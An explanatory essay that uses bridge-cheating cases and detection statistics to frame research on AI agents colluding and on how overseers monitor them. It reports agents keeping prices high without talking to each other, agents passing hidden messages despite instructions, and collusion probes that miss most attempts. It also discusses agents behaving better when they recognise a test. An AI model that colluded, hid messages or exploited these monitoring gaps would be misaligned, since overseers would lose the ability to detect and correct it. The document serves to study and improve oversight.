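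At the 1975 world championship in Bermuda, the organisers combined bidding boxes with screens. *Trouble in Bermuda*, a newspaper report from that February, describes a screen that stood diagonally across the table, so that each player could see one opponent but not their partner. When both players on one side of the screen had chosen their cards, a monitor called out the two bids to the other side. The screen hid faces and gestures, and it made hesitations harder to interpret because either player might have caused the delay. Organisers now encourage players to vary how quickly they send bids across, even when they have nothing to think about. This adds noise to the timing, though a long pause still reveals something if the opponents have been passing throughout.

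The new procedure was slow. The first session of 32 deals took six hours, or more than 11 minutes per deal. Players also had to explain their bids in writing to the opponent on their own side of the screen, and partners sometimes gave different explanations of the same bid. The appeals committee ruled on three such cases in the first two days.

The screens did not extend below the table. During a match between Italy and France, an American journalist, Bruce Keidan, noticed the Italian player Gianfranco Facchini moving his feet strangely. According to the American Contract Bridge League (ACBL), the president of the World Bridge Federation watched and then assigned two observers. They and Keidan reported that Facchini stretched out his feet several times during the bidding or before the opening lead, and apparently touched the toes of his partner, Sergio Zucchelli. Facchini did not move his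 feet at other times, and Zucchelli kept his still.

The federation wanted European observers to watch the pair's next match, but rumours had spread and the North American team refused to play against them, so the federation held a hearing immediately. Facchini blamed nervous tension, and Zucchelli said he had been unaware of any movement. An expert had analysed some of the hands, but the committee could not link the foot movements to the bidding or play. It severely reprimanded the pair for improper conduct, and the president later said that they were guilty only of improper foot movements.

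The organisers put coffee tables under the card tables, which blocked the movements without anyone having to work out what they meant. Screens at major events now reach the floor.

### Detecting, decoding and proving

The officials in Bermuda had detected what looked like a signal. To decode it, they needed a rule that connected the movements with the hidden cards. To prove cheating, they would also have had to show that the partners had agreed on such a rule and used it.

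Decoding takes a lot of data. Suppose observers see four signals, each with two possible meanings. A wrong rule has a one in 16 chance of fitting all four, so an analyst who tries 20 unrelated rules has a 72 percent chance of finding at least one that fits by luck. The officials in 1975 needed to watch for longer, but the rumours forced them to act. An overseer who suspects AI agents of signalling faces the same choice between stopping them early and collecting enough evidence to understand what they are doing.

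By 2014, the European Bridge League was filming matches to broadcast online. Its president, Yves Aubry, wrote in a letter published by the bridge news site Neapolitan Club that officials had closely watched three pairs at that year's European championships in Opatija, Croatia, but could not prove any cheating. No player complained during the event. People began to study the films only after players were publicly accused in August and September 2015, according to Neapolitan Club's *EBL President's Report about Cheating* (2016). By then, the league had held much of the evidence for more than a year.

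Accusers said the Israeli pair Lotan Fisher and Ron Schwartz signalled by where they placed the board, the case that holds the four hands before play. Screens don't prevent this if the partner can see the board, and somebody has to handle the board on every deal. Neapolitan Club reported that the ACBL's ethics committee unanimously found "overwhelming evidence" that the pair had colluded and expelled them. The European league banned each of them for five years and banned them for life from playing as partners.

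A German pair, Josef Piekarek and Alexander Smirnov, pleaded guilty to showing the strength of their hands by how they placed their bidding cards on a tray. Tournaments had replaced the monitor who called out the bids with a tray that players slide under the screen, so each player saw the bidding cards as their partner had placed them. In an extract from their confession published by Neapolitan Club, they explained that the tray was sometimes big enough to allow different placements. A monitor reading out the bids would have removed this signal, as would a tray with a fixed slot for each card.

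### The angle of a card

The third case concerned how Fulvio Fantoni and Claudio Nunes, who played for Monaco, laid their opening leads on the table. Maaijke Mevius, a Dutch amateur, watched films of six of their 13 matches in Opatija. She came to believe that the player leading placed the card vertically if he still held an ace, king or queen in that suit, and horizontally if he did not. She sent her idea to Kit Woolsey, a professional player, without telling him which matches she had used. He added that the card was sometimes also vertical when it was the player's only one in the suit. His version correctly predicted the position of 82 of 85 leads.

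The European league's disciplinary commission found the pair guilty in July 2016, and they appealed. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's ruling, *Fulvio Fantoni & Claudio Nunes v. European Bridge League* (2018), sets out both sides' evidence. Nicolas Hammond, a statistical expert for the league, examined 112 leads and tested both parts of the rule. Six of the seven single-card leads fitted Woolsey's clause, but Hammond dropped the clause because seven leads were too few to confirm it. The table shows how well Mevius's rule alone fitted all 112 leads.

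| Position of the card | Hidden ace, king or queen in the suit | None |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vertical | 42 | 5 |
| Horizontal | 3 | 62 |

Hammond calculated that if the positions were unrelated to the cards held, the chance of getting this table was about 1 in 7 × 10²⁰.

The players denied using a code. Their experts objected that anyone who searches a set of data for a pattern will find one, and that the same data cannot then confirm it. One expert presented another rule for the same leads, in which a card was vertical if, for example, the suit contained a king, or both an ace and a 4. The experts also complained that many cards lay diagonally and that the league's analysts had forced these into one group or the other, or left them out. Another expert pointed out that the chance of seeing such data if the players were innocent is not the same as the chance that they were innocent.

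The league replied that the rule also fitted matches Mevius had not studied. In seven of these, all 59 leads fitted after the league excluded three single-card leads and one card that had changed position. Woolsey had already looked at some of those matches, but Mevius had formed the rule without them. The league also accepted the angles measured by one of the players' experts, who found that 98 of 113 cards lay within 20 degrees of vertical or horizontal and none lay between 40 and 50 degrees.

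### Why the players won their appeal

The court required "comfortable satisfaction", a standard between a balance of probability and proof beyond reasonable doubt that becomes stricter as the charge becomes more serious. In January 2018 a majority of the three arbitrators found that the league had not met this standard, and the court set aside the league's decision.

The majority thought that diagonal cards and the eight mismatches would have misled the partner. They were also unconvinced that the code was useful. A bridge expert for the players had reviewed more than 50 hands and said that the code could not be applied in 21 of them. He said that in five others, not even an average player who knew what the code revealed would have played as the pair did. The league's bridge expert, who had reviewed eight to ten hands, could only guess at the reasons. Two of the league's statisticians conceded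 that they might not know the whole code, and the majority considered this too risky a basis for a punishment.

Some of these reasons are weaker than others. A code doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. In Hammond's table, the position of the card gives about 0.6 bits about whether the player held a high card, and a perfect signal would give 0.97. The majority also criticised the league for leaving out cards that didn't fit either direction, but this applies mainly to a later calculation that omitted 35 of 104 leads. Hammond's first count assigned diagonal cards to the nearer direction and left out only two of 114 deals, one of which had no lead.

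The evidence about how the pair played is harder to dismiss, because the offence requires partners to exchange information, and a partner who understood a signal should usually have acted on it. The league suggested that the players sometimes departed from the code to avoid detection. That is possible, but the same argument could explain away any mismatch.

Boonstra and Meester later reanalysed the statistics. They start from the odds that a pair used this code before anyone looks at the data, then multiply by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the code explains the data than chance does:

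odds after the data = likelihood ratio × odds before the data

If players follow the code nine times in ten, the ratio is about 4 × 10¹⁹. (The paper gives the number of matches as 83, but its result corresponds to the 82 in the award.) This method also deals with the problem of fitting a code after the fact. Suppose that one pair in 1,000 cheats by the position of its cards and could choose any of a million codes. The odds that a pair is using this particular code are then about one to a billion before the data and 40 billion to one in favour afterwards.

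This calculation compares the code only with chance. It does not account for the possibility that a player handles strong suits differently out of habit, without any agreement with their partner. The league argued that both players showed the same pattern and that neither had offered an innocent explanation, but it had no direct evidence of an agreement. By contrast, when Major League Baseball investigated the Houston Astros for banging on a trash can to tell batters which pitch was coming, it had 68 witnesses and tens of thousands of messages, photographs and videos. An overseer with complete logs of its AI agents may have evidence closer to baseball's.

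The court stressed that its ruling "does not mean that the Players are innocent of any wrongdoing". The league decided not to appeal, according to Neapolitan Club (2018), but IMP's *EBL blijft Fantoni en Nunes weren* (2018), from a Dutch bridge magazine, reports that the league still barred both men from its events. Italy's bridge federation had given them a three-year suspension, which ended after the court's decision. The case had taken more than two years from the first accusation, and the result depended partly on what a few degrees in a card's angle meant. A rule that every opening lead must lie the same way would have closed the alleged channel with almost no inconvenience to honest players, and nobody would have had to prove what the angle meant.

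### Online play and the search for lucky guesses

Screens and bidding boxes became irrelevant in 2020, when the pandemic moved most elite bridge online and partners could phone each other. *After year of 'rampant' cheating, elite bridge tries to clean up* (University of Cincinnati, 2021) cites players, officials and data analysts who described a surge in cheating and a backlog of cases. The ACBL's online rules prohibited partners from communicating during a hand except through chat visible to the whole table. But the ACBL could not see into players' homes, so it needed a test based on outcomes.

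Hammond argues that breaking codes is inadequate against pairs who keep changing them, so he looks for players who guess right too often, according to *Detecting Cheating at Bridge*, a forum discussion of his work. Schneier on Security's *Cheating at Professional Bridge* (2016) also describes looking for plays that keep succeeding when they should fail, given what the player is allowed to know. The economist Richard Zeckhauser, in *Cheating Detection*, suggests comparing a pair's bidding and defence with how well each member plays as declarer, when the partner's cards are face up and secret signals are useless. Each pair's play as declarer is then its own baseline. An overseer could similarly compare what AI agents achieve together with what they achieve alone.

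In February 2024 the ACBL began screening online players with software called EDGAR, short for "Everyone Deserves a Game Above Reproach". According to the EDGAR Association's *FAQ*, its many tests concentrate on decisions where skill makes little difference but knowledge of the partner's hand makes a large one. The software needs a few hundred to several thousand deals to identify a cheat, and it can miss people who cheat subtly or only occasionally.

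One detector looks for strange opening leads, such as a low card from a suit headed by the ace and queen. ACBL District 11's *ACBL Computer Based Cheating Detection* (2025) quotes the developers' finding that the weakest players make such leads about once in 40 times and the strongest about once in 1,700. The leads fail about 52 percent of the time whatever the player's ability, because the partner does not hold the right high card. A beginner's strange leads should therefore fail often, while those of a player who knows the partner's cards will not.

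An honest pair would succeed with at least 18 of 20 such leads only about once in 9,700 tries. But if the ACBL tested 40,000 honest pairs, each with 20 such leads, about four would do as well by luck and could be wrongly suspected. Combining many detectors over many deals reduces this problem, but how much depends on the error rate of the whole system.

### How many of the accused are innocent?

EDGAR's makers have published no such rate in their public explanations, though they say they calibrate the detectors conservatively. According to the EDGAR Association (2023), they first check that a new detector separates known cheats from an equal number of pairs they consider innocent. They then run it on thousands of pairs and investigate the outliers by hand. When they first built the software, these investigations confirmed every flag. But the investigators started with pairs the software had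 already marked as suspicious, so their confirmations are not fully independent. The known cheats had been caught by other methods, so the tests provide little evidence about cheats who use subtler methods.

In *CBCD Update*, Sealy (2026) reports that by the end of June 2026 the ACBL had requested checks on 80,521 players and the software had flagged 2,097 people, including 914 found by following up the partners of other flagged players. If the software wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest players, about 800 of those people would be innocent. At one in 10,000, about eight would be. Both rates sound low, but they would justify very different treatment of a flagged player.

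The number of dismissed cases does not show which is closer to the truth. The ACBL had dismissed only four, but most people received a warning or a standard penalty and never went to arbitration, which has a $900 filing fee. In the four arbitrations completed between February and July 2026, arbitrators found six players responsible and two not responsible. Those few contested cases are not enough to estimate an error rate for the rest.

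The ACBL has also described the flags inconsistently. In March 2024, *EDGAR Update* (Sealy, 2024) defined a "red" result as cheating beyond a reasonable doubt. That September, a letter to ACBL members called the software "simply a tool for flagging suspicious activity". The second description is closer to how arbitration works, because the ACBL relies there on an official's own analysis of dozens of deals and does not use EDGAR's statistics as evidence. Human review is a useful second check, but anyone who picks the most suspicious deals out of thousands can make a lucky pair look guilty, so arbitrators also need to see how often the pair's odd choices failed.

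Separate evidence makes a flag much more credible. Up to August 2025, the software flagged 5.4 percent of the players submitted for checking, and most of the players initially flagged had come to the ACBL's attention through complaints. Over the next six months, the ACBL selected nearly all the players at random, and the software flagged 1.1 percent.

The international chess federation's *AC Regulations 2022* (2022) make this distinction explicit. For games played in person, when there is no evidence besides the statistics, they require a result that about one honest player in 3.5 million would reach by chance. If there is other evidence, a result that about one honest player in 160 would reach by chance can support it. Among 80,000 honest players, the stricter threshold would probably produce no false accusations, while the weaker one would produce about 500.

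## Tests and observations of AI agents

Researchers can come close to testing AI agents in the same situation twice, once with a clear view of each other and once without, which a bridge official cannot do with a pair suspected of cheating. They have done this most often in simulated markets, where the experimenter sets the costs and the demand and so knows what competing sellers would charge. Evidence about secret messages is thinner. Dineen, Ren and colleagues found in *Despite Instructions* (2026) that current agents can pass hidden messages in tests even when their instructions forbid it. Mathew, Matthews and colleagues report in *Hidden in Plain Text* (2025) that paraphrasing hinders such messages but does not fully stop them.

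### High prices without a message

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* showed that simple programs that learn by trial and error can reach high prices without communicating, but these programs need long training first, and language models do not. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents based on GPT-4 run competing firms for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion or that the rival was also a program. The agents could influence each other only through their prices.

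Prices settled above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions. One version included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. The other only restated the goal of profit, and it led to clearly higher prices than the first and to profits close to what a monopolist would have earned. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly.

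The agents' notes suggest that they kept prices high to avoid a price war. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To check whether such thoughts affected the prices, Fish and colleagues ran a test that would be impossible with an airline executive. They reset the runs to an earlier round, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set its price again. The agent charged substantially more.

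Auctions gave similar results, though the wording mattered even more. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item that both valued equally, so competition should have left them almost no profit. Agents reminded that low bids mean higher profits kept 11.5 percent of the item's value on average, compared with 0.6 percent for agents reminded that high bids win more often. *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* also reports that agents in small repeated auctions colluded without communicating, but went back to competing as the number of bidders grew.

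In a double auction, however, messages between sellers did affect asking prices. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, had five AI sellers and five AI buyers trade for 30 rounds, with a competitive price of $90. Sellers who could message each other kept asking for more than $90, while those who could not did so only in the first ten rounds. Trading prices differed less, averaging $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, and the margins of error overlap. Sellers with messages did not earn more in total. Sellers without messages may have done worse here than in the experiment by Fish and colleagues because these buyers could refuse to pay, whereas a formula determined demand in the earlier experiment.

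### What the sellers have in common

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tested which differences between sellers make silent collusion harder. The table shows how far prices rose above the competitive level when the sellers were agents based on the model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
| --- | --- |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
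| One patient agent and one that cares only about immediate profit | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

A difference in model size hardly reduced collusion, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Differences in goals or information reduced it much more. Adding sellers eventually reduced it too, but an overseer can't assume five is enough, since Anthropic's pricing agents colluded in groups of three to eight.

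The information agents receive may matter as much as the model they run on. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market where the cheapest seller gets every sale. Agents that saw the raw history of rivals' prices and set a new price every round could keep prices high. Agents that received summaries of their own profits, and revised their pricing only every 25 rounds, moved towards competition. The two set-ups differ in several ways, so this comparison cannot show which restriction had the most effect.

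### Do copies match more often than different models?

If shared habits were the main cause of high prices, markets where every seller runs the same model should be the most collusive. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this with cheap models from four companies. Four sellers competed for 200 rounds without communicating, and Lee ran each combination of models 20 times. Lee measured collusion by how far profits rose from the competitive level towards the monopoly level.

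Claude markets covered 79 percent of that distance, Gemini markets 72 percent and DeepSeek markets 24 percent. GPT markets gained nothing, because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level and drove customers away. As a group, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than same-model markets. Mixtures that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than the same-model markets of the models they combined, while mixtures that included Claude were less collusive. Only the market with one seller from each company was significantly less collusive than the average same-model market.

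Lee also cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which three pairs of identical models did not collude more than three mixed pairs. In markets, the choice of model therefore seems to matter more than whether the sellers are the same model.

Sellers who watch each other's prices can adjust until they agree, so a market is a poor test of focal points. In a better test, each agent makes one choice without contacting the others. Dineen and colleagues asked separate copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to match four values with four sentences about the weather. The copies favoured the same order, from clear skies to thunderstorms. They also agreed completely about compass directions when asked separately, but were less consistent when they had to act on that agreement.

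This agreement may not come from shared weights. Almost anyone would put clear skies at one end and thunderstorms at the other, and a different model probably would too. Shared weights also may not explain why Anthropic's 18 agents chose the same branch name. A tester could check by giving the same choices to pairs of copies of one model and to pairs of different models, then comparing how often each kind of pair matches. The test needs few resources, and an overseer could use choices from the actual task, such as which of ten findings to approve first.

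### Mistakes and traits in common

Different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. With four possible answers, two models choosing at random among the wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies.

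This weakens the case for diverse monitors but doesn't destroy it. Suppose each of two monitors misses 10 percent of bad approvals. If their misses are unrelated, 1 percent of bad approvals will get past both. If the second misses half of what the first misses, 5 percent will. The 60 percent figure can't be used directly in this calculation, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong and doesn't show how often that happens. An overseer has to measure the overlap on the kind of case its monitors will review.

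A monitor that resembles the agents may also be too generous to them. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that mistakes were becoming more alike as models improved. This supports Anderson's advice to choose monitors from another model family, but good models from different companies can still make similar mistakes.

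Training a model on another model's output can pass on preferences that the output never mentions. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. When they trained another copy of the original model on those lists, it named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. The effect appeared mainly when both models had the same starting point. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way, even after the researchers filtered the data.

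This can happen without anyone intending it, so it is not collusion. It is still a reason not to train a monitor on text written by the agents it will watch, at least when both began as the same model. Reading the text first would not remove the risk, because the numbers look harmless to any reader.

### Comparing messages with actions

Even honest explanations from pricing agents don't rule out collusion, so an auditor also needs to look at what the agents do. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) studied nine models and found that the most collusive one accurately reported its cooperative intent, although its stated reasoning did not reflect how it set prices. The model whose reasoning best reflected its pricing still charged more than the competitive price, and a monitor looking for deception would have had no reason to stop it.

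In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) audited agents' messages and actions separately. They gave teams of agents jobs such as scheduling meetings, sharing out software tasks and transferring hospital patients. They calculated how much reward each agent lost compared with its best available choice. If two agents with a private channel lost less than their teammates, the pair had an advantage. Another model scored the messages for signs of collusion.

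Adding a private channel increased the pair's advantage in 11 of 19 models, although nobody had told the agents to favour themselves. The messages looked markedly more collusive in only two models. The count of 11 is too weak to support Nakamura and colleagues' conclusion that most models tend to collude when they get the chance. If the channel made no difference, the advantage would still rise by chance in about half of the models, and in 11 or more of 19 about one time in three.

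The private messages are also inconclusive. In one example, an agent claims a poster-copying job and suggests that its partner choose something else to avoid duplicating work, which is hard to distinguish from good teamwork. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of an extra channel.

When the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 of 19 models, a result that chance alone would produce only about once in 100 tries. Some agents still colluded only "on paper", planning it in their messages but often choosing actions that did no harm. Some colluders got in each other's way because they picked the same attractive task. Across the 19 models, the scores for messages and for actions had a weak negative correlation. A monitor that read only the messages would have flagged some harmless pairs and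 missed some harmful ones.

The audit also shows that overseers should look most closely at the agent that controls shared resources. In the hospital task, coalitions usually got what they wanted if they included that agent and did worse without it. Auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records both reduced collusion. But the researchers knew in advance which agents belonged to the coalition and needed that knowledge to calculate their advantage score, whereas an overseer would have to find the coalition first.

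### Reading activity inside a model

An auditor with access to a model's internals can use a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers the model computes while it writes. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained probes on committee discussions in which they had told some agents to collude, then tested the probes on other tasks in a benchmark called NARCBench. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen colluding group scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

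The best probing method for each of four models scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on a card game with hidden signals, which was not used to train the probes. A Claude model given the transcripts and some examples caught only 11 of 20 colluding groups. But the probes generalized only partly to settings where agents had colluded without being instructed to. In one of these settings, the agents mentioned their coordination in just 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so a monitor reading the transcripts would have had very little evidence of it.

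Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, point out that in the original tests of collusion probes, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. They added agents that received the same instruction and refused. The NARCBench probe could not distinguish these refusers from colluders, with an AUROC of 0.46 (0.5 is chance). A second published detector flagged 88 percent of colluders and 85 percent of refusers.

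Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe on examples that included refusers. It separated the two groups perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the model's input. Such a probe could still help against an outsider who secretly instructs the agents, but it would be much less useful when agents decide to collude by themselves, because there is no instruction to detect.

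An agent's decision to collude does seem to leave some trace that a probe can detect. When agents with identical prompts chose freely whether to join, a probe trained on their choices scored 0.73 without an instruction to collude. Probes also scored 0.995 on agents that researchers had trained to pursue a collusive goal.

Despite those scores, the monitors missed most attempts when held to a false-alarm rate an overseer could tolerate. When allowed to flag only 1 percent of honest groups, the probe trained on decisions caught 45 percent of attempts. The best monitor reading the agents' public positions caught 5 percent, partly because in 57 percent of attempts no colluder argued for the group's goal before the vote. On unfamiliar tasks, probes caught only 17 to 23 percent. At those detection rates, if one discussion in 1,000 were collusive, only about one flag in 50 would be correct. Companies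 that rent a model and cannot see its internals also cannot use probes.

### Groups that do worse without colluding

A team can cause harm even if none of its members is working against the overseer. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on software and consulting work. The teams acted less safely, and much of the difference came from members leaving responsibility to each other. They checked less and more often ignored a problem or passed it on.

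More conversation did not reliably help, whether the agents chatted as a group or criticised each other's work. Naming one agent as safety lead did help, as did having the coordinator publish a safety specification. An outcome test would flag a team that produced an unsafe result without conspiring, just as it would flag a conspiracy.

### A social network for agents

In January 2026, a site called Moltbook opened, and the public saw large numbers of AI agents talking to each other. It worked like the discussion site Reddit, except that agents were supposed to write the posts while people watched. Some posts seemed to show agents founding religions or wanting to hide from humans.

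People were behind much of the activity on Moltbook. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz (2026), found about 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, roughly 88 agents each. The site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person running a script. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to separate agents that ran on a regular schedule from accounts that people were probably prompting. None of the viral episodes in the study began with a clearly autonomous agent.

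Moltbook is therefore weak evidence that agents want to conspire, though it shows how easily observers mistake human writing for a machine's intentions. The message board at OpenAI is much stronger evidence, because the agents there were working on tasks OpenAI assigned, and Wijk and colleagues could study the agents' reasoning as well as their notes.

### How far the comparison with people holds

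Copies of a model begin with the same habits, so starting a code will probably be easier for them than it has been for people evading censors. Lee's markets suggest that shared weights do not automatically lead to more collusion, but those agents only needed to keep prices up, which they could do without a code.

Unlike prison guards, an overseer of AI agents can run each instance on a separate machine with no shared storage. This leaves the instances little to coordinate by except focal points and the errors they have in common. But companies put agents in teams so that they can exchange work, and OpenAI's package store shows how easily an overseer can miss a shared service.

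**Memory.** Human bidders colluded more once they had experience, which nobody can erase. An overseer can erase an AI agent's memory, but would have to erase nearly all of it to prevent collusion. Lee's agents remembered only a table of the last 20 rounds and two notes of up to 40 words each, yet the Claude markets still got most of the way to monopoly profits. Erasing notes also harms honest work. When Fish and colleagues had an agent run a firm with no competitors, it found the best price in all 12 runs with its notes and in only 6 of 12 without them.

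An overseer with full logs avoids much of the uncertainty that wartime censors had about what happened. The logs are less useful for working out why agents acted as they did, as the mismatch between messages and actions in Colosseum shows.

The overseer's largest advantage is that it can rerun an agent's review with a colleague's post removed or the author's name hidden. One rerun proves little because models vary from run to run. Suppose a reviewer approves a worthless finding 30 percent of the time when it sees nothing from its colleagues and 60 percent of the time after reading a certain post. With about 40 runs of each version, the overseer would detect the difference four times in five. If the post raised the rate only to 35 percent, the overseer would need about 1,400 runs of each.

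A rerun also has to reproduce everything else the agent could see, including websites and shared files, which may have changed. An agent that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Nakamura and colleagues designed their tasks to make this less likely but did not measure it.

The spies, cartels and card cheats in the historical record are there because they wanted to evade their monitors. In most experiments with AI agents, the researchers supplied the motive. Fish and colleagues asked their agents to pursue profit, and the colluding agents in NARCBench were ordered to collude. Colosseum's test without such orders gave an unclear result. The OpenAI incident shows that an ordinary assignment can give agents a motive, particularly if they can't complete it alone, but one incident is not enough to estimate how often this happens. The human cases are therefore a better guide to what determined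 evaders can do than to how many AI agents will try to evade monitoring.

The overseer also controls much of the agents' motive to coordinate. In the double auctions run by Agrawal and colleagues, sellers traded at an average of $90.52 without a warning that a regulator was reading their messages, and $86.24 with one. When the chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission sellers with poor margins, the average rose to $96.26. Adding the regulator warning to that threat made almost no difference, with an average of $96.16.

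A rule in the prompt may not restrain AI agents the way fear of the police restrained many Weibo users. Lee reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that telling agents not to collude did not reduce collusion, while outside enforcement did.

**Stability.** Lessons about how people wrote letters in 1942 can still apply generations later, but companies replace AI models every few months. The tendency to keep prices high has persisted through at least one such change, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Yet Lee's four models, all on sale in the same month, ranged from almost full collusion to none. Test results for one model are a poor guide to its successor, so an overseer has to repeat the tests after every upgrade.
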